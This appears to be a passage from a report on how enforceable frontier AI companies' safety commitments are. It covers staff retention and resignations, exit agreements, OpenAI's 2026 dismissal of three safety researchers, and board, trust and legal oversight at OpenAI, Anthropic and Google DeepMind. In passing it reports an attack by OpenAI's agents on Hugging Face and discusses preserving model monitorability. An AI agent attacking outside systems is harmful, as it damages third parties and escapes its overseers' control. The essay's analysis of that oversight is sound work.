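Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, is an earlier example. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that people there and across the industry had planned to get voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds and then use them as a template for laws. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to put safety requirements on the most powerful models. Kokotajlo called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan. He and a former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith. OpenAI could favour regulation and still oppose this bill, but Kokotajlo had joined with a definite idea of what the company would do.

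### What the retention figures show

The most widely quoted figures on staff retention come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025). The firm used its own data platform, which tracks more than 650 million professionals and which the report also advertises.

| Company | Staff hired from 2021 to early 2023 who were still there two years later | How much likelier engineers were to leave for Anthropic than the reverse |
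|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | Nearly 11 times |
| OpenAI | 67% | 8 times |
| Meta | 64% | Not reported |

Anthropic's lead of two percentage points over Google DeepMind is too small to mean anything. Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, and had hired nearly all of them since 2021. In a group of about that size, the lead amounts to roughly two people. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is about 11 people, which is harder to attribute to chance.

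The figures on moves between companies may partly reflect company size. Pasricha gives OpenAI 770 employees and Anthropic 300 in late 2023. If everyone at both companies had been equally likely to switch, about 2.6 people would have left OpenAI for Anthropic for each person who went the other way. If SignalFire's eight-to-one ratio compares numbers of moves, size would leave a factof of about three unexplained. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that SignalFire's researchers also expected some of the difference because Anthropic was "the hot new startup".

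Pay is the hardest motive to separate from mission. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered enormous salaries to a small number of AI researchers. According to OODAloop, Amodei said he would not match the offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and that his employees were staying anyway. That is some evidence that they valued something besides salary, but they also owned shares in Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at roughly $1.5 trillion when it listed. Each share gained less than those totals suggest, because Anthropic issued new shares in between. Even so, staying was probably the better-paid choice for many employees, which they could have hoped for in 2025 but could not have known.

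A company's ranking also depends heavily on the measure used. Meta has the lowest retention in the table, yet SignalFire named it "Best in Show" in August 2025 because two engineers had joined for each one who left. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that Anthropic's and OpenAI's small size and short history make their retention hard to assess.

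A safety reputation probably helped Anthropic somewhat, but these numbers don't measure how much. They cover whole companies, so they don't show whether safety researchers stayed longer than salespeople, and they don't include anyone's reasons for leaving.

### Departures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic exists because of a dispute about whether OpenAI was living up to its mission. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some added that Amodei and Altman did not get along. Anthropic also made later resignations easier, because researchers who lost faith in OpenAI could now work on frontier models there instead.

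Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to continue much the same research.

Others left around the same time. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. SignalFire's figures imply that OpenAI normally lost about 18% of its staff a year. At that rate, a group of 30 would have lost about four people in eight months, but this group lost about 14. The total depends on Kokotajlo's judgement of who counted as a safety researcher, but Goldman names ten people who had gone, including Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, but gave no number of its own.

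Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, but said he could not speak for all of them. John Schulman, a co-founder on Goldman's list, said instead that he was leaving to concentrate on alignment research, and not because OpenAI had failed to support it. He joined Anthropic, then left about six months later to help start another company.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that when an organisation gets worse, the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave. If so, a wave of resignations hurts a company once but makes it easier to weaken safety commitments again, because fewer people remain who would object. Kokotajlo said OpenAI's remaining safety staff had less and less influence, though he had left by then and was relying partly on what friends told him. The departures also strengthened a rival, since several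 of the people Goldman names followed Leike to Anthropic. Whether their move improved safety depends on whether Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI.

News reports often paired two resignations from February 2026, although the two people had quite different reasons for leaving. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic. In his farewell letter he wrote about AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises, and about how hard he had found it to let his values govern his actions. He hoped to write and perhaps study poetry. He did not name a commitment that Anthropic had broken, so his letter is weak evidence about any particular policy.

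Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, had a narrower objection, to the advertisements planned for ChatGPT. She did not oppose advertising in general, but people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and she thought advertising built on those conversations could manipulate users. Her objection concerned privacy and commercial pressure, not catastrophic risk, so she is not another example of a safety researcher who gave up on a frontier company.

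### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Former employees are useful witnesses only if they are free to talk. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking what he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth.

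Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have existed and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI similar powers. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also banned criticism. He said the company had stopped using such terms and would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns.

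These agreements make the earlier record hard to interpret, because someone who left OpenAI in 2022 and said nothing may have been happy with the company or may have wanted to keep their equity.

In June 2024 thirteen people signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, regulators and outside experts, and to support open criticism. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, and that many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

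California's SB 53 has since filled part of this gap. It protects certain safety staff who tell the authorities, or managers with the power to act, about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It does not give the same protection to those who talk to a journalist or a private evaluator.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, drew more than 1,100 signatures from people at AI companies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of them came from OpenAI employees. The 2024 letter had only 13 signatures, but the increase doesn't by itself show that staff became much more willing to speak out, because signing the 2026 letter was much safer. The 2024 letter accused employers of silencing people, while the 2026 letter asked the US government for help with a problem that all the companies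 shared, and several chief executives supported a slowdown within months.

Staff do not always use their influence to push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless he came back. Their motives included loyalty and anger at a decision that the board had barely explained. Many also stood to lose a lot of money if a pending share sale, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, fell through.

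### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the end of September 2026. It announced that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). About a week later, the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, giving a separate explanation for each case.

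Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him, without giving details, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. The letter says that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability, which means keeping AI systems' reasoning readable enough for people to check. This required him to share material with outsiders. He said he had removed sensitive details first, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work.

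Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, not outside partners. She had permission to use the account for recruiting, and asked for the access to end when she no longer needed it. She said that the IT department left it in place, that she opened a sensitive message by accident, and that she told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied giving The Information the material for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Balesni wrote separately that he thought OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

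OpenAI said the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It said its work required a high degree of trust. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the company's claim that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies.

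The two sides disagree mainly about whether the researchers' actions broke the rules. The researchers accept that Korbak talked to METR, that Balesni shared documents and that Wang opened the email. OpenAI calls the policies clear, while the researchers say some of them were changing from week to week. The policies' text and issue dates would do much to settle this, but OpenAI has not released them. Outsiders therefore have a detailed account from the researchers and only a general denial from OpenAI, though an employer may have good legal and privacy reasons for saying little about a dismissal.

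Wang's case fits OpenAI's explanation better than the idea of a campaign against outside scrutiny, because a misread email has no obvious connection with safety. Korbak's case fits OpenAI's explanation less well, because he lost his job about a month after METR published a detailed report on one of the most embarrassing events in OpenAI's history, and he says the reason concerned his contact with METR.

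In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment, and that a memo he had sent the board about poor security was part of the reason he was fired. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals could discourage others from speaking. Korbak and colleagues argue that if behaviour that seemed normal last month can now get people fired, everyone has to guess what is allowed. The sensible response is to be very cautious, perhaps by not answering an evaluator's question until a lawyer has looked at it. They had no way to measure this effect from outside, and they had an obvious interest in describing their dismissal as a threat to everyone. Their remedy would demand little of OpenAI, though. They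 asked it to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Doing both would make OpenAI's account of the dismissals more believable.

### How far to trust staff accounts

People who speak publicly about a frontier company are an unusual group, and the number of critics among them is very weak evidence of how common their opinion is. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 100 of whom have serious worries about safety, and one in 20 of those talks to a reporter. The reporter hears from five people. The reporter would also hear from five if 1,000 employees were worried but fear kept all but one in 200 of them quiet.

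Staff accounts are better evidence of particular events than of a company's culture. If a former employee says that managers refused a request for chips, other people who were in the room can confirm or deny it. A claim that "the culture is broken" is harder to use, because two honest people who worked together can disagree about it.

Money can bias former employees as well as current ones. Those who kept their shares lose money if the price falls, while others have moved to a rival or started organisations that depend on concern about AI. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler has a professional interest in the subject because he co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. That doesn't make him wrong, but he also doesn't say how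 many researchers he means.

A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Kokotajlo risked most of his wealth to keep his right to criticise OpenAI. That is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but no evidence that he counted the safety staff correctly.

| Account | Reason for caution | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo on the 2024 losses at OpenAI | He had quit over safety and chose whom to count | Goldman names ten people who left |
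| Leike on safety losing out to products | He joined a competitor almost immediately | Other staff described refused requests for computing power |
| Amodei on staff turning down Meta | He was also speaking to possible recruits and investors | SignalFire's retention figures, though rising share values could explain them too |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni on their dismissals | They were defending their reputations | They concede much of the conduct and give details that OpenAI could refute |

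The largest gap in the evidence is the silence of contented employees and of those bound by confidentiality agreements. Companies could partly fill it by having an outside body run anonymous surveys, asking, for example, whether people had raised a safety concern in the past year and what became of it. Without such surveys, criticism from people who chose to stay is especially useful, because they have not given up on the company and still have something to lose. This is true of the two Anthropic research leaders who publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning.

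### What happens as the workforce grows

Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 late that year and more than 5,000 by November 2026. Even if all 300 had stayed, they would now make up less than 6% of the staff. Nearly everyone else joined a company that already had a well-known product and billions of dollars from outside investors. Many of them presumably came for the pay, the shares or the chance to work on the best models.

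Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. A spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision, and Daniela Amodei, its president, said at the listing that a "safety-first" culture set it apart. There seems to be no public survey of why employees joined frontier AI companies, let alone one that compares answers from year to year. The idea that later hires care less about safety is plausible, but it rests on arithmetic and a few interviews.

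Growth might not reduce the share of employees who join for the mission. A famous company gets far more applicants, so it can select more carefully for motives as well as skills, and Zarkesh, a severe critic, still thinks Anthropic selects for altruistic people. The number of mission-driven employees matters as well as their share. If only a tenth of 5,000 employees had joined because of the mission, that would be 500 people, several times Anthropic's entire staff in early 2023. A letter from 500 employees would attract a lot of attention, though they would find it harder to win an internal argument against the other 4,500.

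Growth also makes it cheaper, relative to its revenue, for a company to disappoint these researchers. In the earlier example, the careful company had to pay its researcher about $100,000 more a year after dropping a policy. The same raise for 500 researchers would cost $50 million a year. Anthropic took about eight days on average to bring in that much revenue in the first half of 2025, and less than seven hours in the third quarter of 2026.

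However, higher pay may no longer keep employees who are already rich. Palazzolo pointed out in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that the listing would make many employees millionaires and perhaps some of them billionaires. Someone with $20 million in shares can afford to resign on principle, or just to retire. The company may again depend more on its mission to keep these employees. The listing is only weeks old, so it is too early to know.

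Anthropic may also find it harder to recruit from the community that supplied its first staff. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its San Francisco office to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful successors. However, the protest is weak evidence about job applications, and nobody has published figures showing that safety researchers have stopped applying.

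Newer employees, including those who joined mainly for the money, will have some formal power at Anthropic. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock for staff other than the co-founders, which carries votes on a few matters but no right to profits. These votes let employees, acting together with the founders, overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

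## Who inside a company can enforce a safety commitment

A safety commitment is usually kept or broken when a few people decide whether a rule applies to a model that is nearly ready to ship. Employees' votes at Anthropic would matter only much later, in a rare fight over who runs the company.

To enforce a safety commitment, someone has to interpret it and conclude that it covers the case, and someone has to be able to stop the release or training run. The decision to stop then holds only if nobody senior enough to overrule it does so, and nobody with the right to amend the commitment changes it so that it no longer applies.

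| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff that advises the chief executive | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | A "governance function" that Google no longer names |
| Stop a release | Chief executive or a delegate; the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same function, and Google's management |
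| Overrule | The non-profit's board | The company's board, most of whose seats the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills | Google's chief executive and the board of its parent, Alphabet |
| Amend | Chief executive, subject to the board | The company's board, after consulting the Trust | Google |

If each of the four powers worked as intended 90% of the time, independently of the others, the commitment would hold only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In practice they are not independent, because the same few people often have several of them. A chief executive who can interpret a rule narrowly also has no need to overrule anyone. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI had already decided that the rule did not apply, so it never had to decide whether to stop anything.

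Boards and committees also depend on what staff tell them. They can't stop a model that they don't know is dangerous.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's original board had about as much power as an overseer can have. It was the board of a non-profit that controlled the business, it answered to no shareholders, and it could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He was back four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

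Fortune (2026) compares the arrangement to the one at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, which kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. Unilever could not easily remove that board, even when its political stand led seven US states to sell almost $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. OpenAI's directors had similar legal protection, but it lasted less than a week. The outcomes probably differed because Unilever could run the rest of its business without Ben & Jerry's, while OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff. The staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them.

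It is less clear that the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman was an attempt to enforce a safety commitment. Fortune writes that the board reportedly acted partly over safety. An independent review that OpenAI commissioned found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts can be reconciled, because a board that can't trust what the chief executive tells it about safety can't enforce the company's safety commitments, even if it has no complaint about a specific model.

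The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave staff almost no explanation and had no successor whom the staff would accept, so a better-prepared board might have won. But OpenAI's growth had made the board's job much harder. By 2023 employees had shares to lose and a large investor to appeal to, neither of which they had in 2018, while the board's legal powers had stayed the same.

### What OpenAI's restructuring changed

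OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when it became an independent committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept only a 26% stake, but it appoints and can remove every director of the business. Ebrahim's conclusion that the non-profit's board gave up nearly three-quarters of its control therefore confuses control with ownership. The Foundation's smaller stake does mean that other shareholders would now bear most of any financial loss from a cautious decision.

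Under a memorandum OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general, its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets all of OpenAI's own thresholds. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission. These terms should be harder to weaken than a commitment in the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI would have to answer to a state government for dropping them.

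However, the committee does not have to approve each release. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates decides. The committee can review that decision and the board can reverse it. If OpenAI needed the committee's approval, the committee could stop a launch by withholding it. Instead, its members have to learn of a problem in time, agree about it and then act against the chief executive's decision. There seems to be no public record of them doing so.

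The other weakness is the overlap in the boards' membership. Ebrahim pointed out that all but one of the directors sat on both boards, and doubted that they could oversee themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final terms protect the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. She still thought it would be hard for directors on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", and noted that outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI governs itself because it has to publish so little.

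OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap. Kolter and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined in September 2026, are directors of the Foundation only. Christiano also attends meetings of the business's board. Neither has a vote on that board, but they can report what they hear there to a committee that has the power to halt a release.

### Anthropic's Trust, founders and staff

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for making sure the company follows its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.0 of the policy, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They had to give the board and the Trust their reasons before going ahead but did not need permission. Sam McCandlish held the post first, and Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024. Both are co-founders,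 so each has interpreted the policy while holding a large personal stake in the company.

Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to balance that kind of interest. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, the Trust was to gain its power over the board gradually. Anthropic pays the trustees for their time, and they choose their successors in consultation with the company.

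The Trust cannot order anyone to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, ask for outside reviews of risk reports, and choose directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, but the Trust would have to do so through the directors it appoints. The board's own role in a release is also uncertain. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

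The Trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, but it can fill only three of those seats entirely on its own. The fourth, which would give it a majority, is a "designated" seat, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. If the Trust names someone to that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on the committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls its board.

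Vacancies weaken the Trust further. In October 2026, one of the four board seats it fills had been empty since May, leaving three directors it had chosen and three it had not. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties under the charter then in force. For at least five months, he could therefore have decided a vote that split along those lines, though nothing suggests that such a vote took place.

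The founders gained their 50.1% vote only as the company prepared to go public. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve it. Until then, ordinary and preferred shareholders had elected the three directors whom the Trust did not choose. Now the founders' holding company decides those elections and most other shareholder votes through a single share. Issuing new stock doesn't dilute that share's voting power, and the founders keep it no matter how much of their wealth they give away. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if a majority of the founders can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three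 founders for 90 days.

The new structure protects Anthropic's commitments from impatient investors but not from the founders. Anthropic's leaders dropped the pause commitment in February 2026 because they thought it was a bad rule, not because any investor forced them to. They would have been just as free to drop it under the new structure.

The rules for amending the Trust have always been its least transparent part. In 2023 Anthropic described a "failsafe" that let large supermajorities of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Critics objected that outsiders could not tell how large the supermajorities had to be. In October 2026 loops found no such override in the company's charter, which let shareholders convert the Trust's special share only if the Trust agreed. loops inferred that the mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Since the listing,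 the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Frazier and Stokel-Walker stress how many parties have to agree before anything changes, but seven founders and a loyal workforce may well think alike.

A Trust with the legal power to act also needs trustees who would recognise a safety problem and be willing to fight over it. In October the four serving trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Christiano, one of the first trustees, left in 2024 and is now at OpenAI's Foundation. The trustees might reply that they can hire technical advisers, and that Bernanke has more experience than most AI researchers of making unpopular decisions in a crisis.

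If the trustees confronted management, their strongest move would be to replace directors until the board was willing to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive in 2023, but staff defeated the attempt by threatening to leave. Anthropic has instead given its staff a formal say. As at OpenAI, the outcome would depend on whether employees believed the overseers or the founders, which is one reason it matters who the company hires as it grows.

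### Google DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to secure outside control of their technology before they had any products. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their work, and Google agreed. Google never disclosed who sat on the board. According to later accounts, the board met once, in 2015, and then lapsed.

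DeepMind's founders spent the next several years negotiating with Google for more independence. They wanted a legal structure closer to a non-profit's, because they did not think a single corporation should control very powerful AI. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks, and that a panel made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. The founders had lost most of their bargaining power when they sold the company to Google. They could still complain or resign, but Google owned the research and paid for the computers.

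Google DeepMind now has internal councils for responsibility and for AGI safety, which review models and safety cases. Their members know the technology far better than an outside trustee could, but they are employees whom Google appoints. The councils' decisions can go up to Google's chief executive and then to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. That is roughly the same share of the shareholder vote as Anthropic's founders have, but Alphabet has no trust like Anthropic's.

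The weapons pledge shows that a founding condition offers little protection without someone outside to enforce it. When Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025, Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind founder who had once insisted on such a ban, co-wrote the blog post explaining the new principles. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but no independent body had to agree with him, and the ethics board that might have asked for an explanation no longer existed.

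### Where OpenAI put its safety staff

Boards meet occasionally, so most day-to-day enforcement depends on employees. OpenAI has repeatedly created specialised safety units and then dissolved them.

| Unit | Its job | What OpenAI did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, from July 2023 | Research on controlling AI much smarter than people | Closed it in May 2024 and moved the work into other research teams |
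| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | Dispersed it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left |
| Mission Alignment, from September 2024 | Explaining and promoting the mission inside and outside the company | Disbanded it by February 2026 and reassigned its few members |
| The wider safety organisation | Safety research and safeguards | Moved it into the research division in July 2026 |

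The four units that OpenAI closed did quite different jobs, and none had a formal veto over a release. When he left, Brundage judged that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either, but his team could only offer that judgement as advice. OpenAI described the end of Mission Alignment as routine reorganisation. It closed that team at about the time it dropped "safely" from the mission description in its tax return, although the two changes may not have had the same cause.

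Companies have good reason to spread safety staff across teams. A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model can change the design while it is still easy to change, unlike the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed, who came in late. A separate safety team also gives everyone else an excuse to treat safety as that team's problem. And no specialised unit could have put Anthropic's jailbreak defences in place alone.

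The first argument against placing safety researchers in product or research teams is that a manager with a launch date then decides what they work on and how well they did. A separate unit has a head who can complain to the chief executive about a shortage of chips, as Jan Leike did. Without that unit, nobody has that job, and outsiders can no longer tell whether the company spends more or less on safety than it used to. With every reorganisation, safety staff also lose some of the working relationships that Ali and colleagues found so important.

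These arguments are mostly about different kinds of work. Research on making models safer probably benefits from being close to the models, but closeness is a problem for people judging whether a finished model is safe enough to release, as it was in the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. Dissolving Superalignment could therefore have been a sensible way to organise research, even though OpenAI had, according to the team's members, broken its promise to them. The July 2026 move is more worrying if it put the people who assess models under the managers who need those models approved. Its effect depends largely on whether the Safety Advisory Group can still take a disagreement to the board's committee without going through research managers.

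This question became more pressing because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month. People inside research might have noticed the gap in monitoring sooner than a separate safety team, but they might also have grown used to it.

### What California and the EU can punish

Everyone in the chain so far got their position from the company or from people its founders chose. Governments have begun to add enforcers whose positions don't depend on either.

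California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, failing to publish the required documents, failing to report a serious safety incident, or making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not for having a weak framework.

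Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, though a watchdog such as the Midas Project can complain. The maximum fine for a violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. An investigation would probably hurt a company more than the fine, because the company would have to hand over records and explain itself in public.

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Companies that sign its code of practice have to review their framework at least every twelve months, attach a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. But the underlying AI Act binds every company that offers a sufficiently powerful model in the EU. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual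 turnover ($1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, test a model itself and restrict its sale.

A signatory that ignores the code does not automatically owe a fine, because fines are for breaking the Act. But it loses its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
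|---|---|---|
| When a framework changes | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | Changelog, and a copy to the AI Office within five business days |
| What it can punish | Breaking one's own framework, missing documents or incident reports, misleading statements | Breaking the Act's duties, refusing information or access, ignoring the Commission's orders |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
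| Who enforces it | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |

These duties have not yet made revisions easier to follow. Zhu found that companies left 60% of material changes at least partly unannounced in three revisions before 2026, and 67% in five revisions afterwards. The sample is too small to show that the law made things worse, but it shows no sign of improvement. Zhu's explanation is that both regimes call for reasons, and a company can give a good reason for a revision without listing what it changed.

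By Zhu's count, xAI made 44 material changes to its framework between December 2025 and June 2026. It published no account of them, although SB 53 had required companies to justify material modifications since January. The Act does not define "material modification", so xAI might argue that it did not have to explain the changes. But one of them removed the framework's honesty threshold, which is hard to describe as a minor change.

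### Whether legal exposure makes promises vaguer

If a state can fine companies for breaking their own rules, company lawyers have a reason to take the rules out. Suppose a framework limits a model's dishonesty to 50% on a named test. If the model scores higher, any outsider with the score can show a violation. If the framework promises only to keep dishonesty at an acceptable level, the company can do the same testing and release the same model with almost no legal risk. SB 53 lets companies decide most of what their frameworks say, so a careful company that commits to a number takes on more liability than a careless company with a vague framework.

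xAI's change fits this argument uncomfortably well, since it came about six months after the law took effect. The fine alone can hardly explain it, because $1 million means little to xAI, and the company had already exceeded its limit twice before the law applied.

Anthropic has responded by keeping two documents. Its *Frontier Compliance Framework* covers its legal duties, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains its broader statement of intent. A company that does this can keep ambitious goals in the voluntary document, where missing them has no legal consequences. But Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from the voluntary policy into the compliance framework, so the framework contains more than a bare minimum. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions from the portal where it publishes them. Readers can see Anthropic's list of changes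 but can't check them against the old text.

Precise promises were not worth much when nobody could enforce them. xAI faced no penalty for exceeding its limit in 2025. Google DeepMind removed the number from its research threshold before SB 53 took effect, so companies were already becoming vaguer for other reasons. Zhu's figures also show no rush to weaken frameworks since then. Weakenings made up 78% of material changes to existing commitments in revisions before 2026 and 72% in those since.

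A regulator can also remove the advantage of being vague by deciding what a framework must contain. The EU has gone further than California, because signatories of its code must define the levels of risk they will accept and justify them to an office that can ask for more. This works only if the office is willing to reject vague frameworks. Companies gain more from being vague in California, where the attorney general can compare a company's conduct only with what the company chose to write.

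Zhu proposes a smaller fix that would work under either law. Companies would have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stricter or looser. A marked-up copy of the old text would meet most of this requirement. Lawyers could still replace a number with the word "acceptable", but the attorney general, the trustees and the company's staff would all be able to see the change.

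## What safety commitments are worth with customers, investors and governments

Customers, investors and governments, as well as regulators, can make a company regret weakening a safety commitment. Customers can spend less, investors can pay less for its shares, and governments can deny it contracts. But these groups mean different things by safety, so a promise that pleases one can annoy another.

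Anthropic had to describe its relationships with customers, investors and governments in its October 2026 prospectus. It told investors that businesses may choose it partly for its focus on safety, so a perceived lapse could harm it disproportionately. It also said its precautions could slow it down relative to rivals.

### How far to trust a prospectus

According to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, modern prospectuses grew out of the railway manias and were meant to tell people what could go wrong with their money. Under US law, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a material misstatement or misleading omission in its prospectus, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Nobody could win such a case over a stated mission to benefit humanity, because courts treat statements that vague as ordinary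 boasting.

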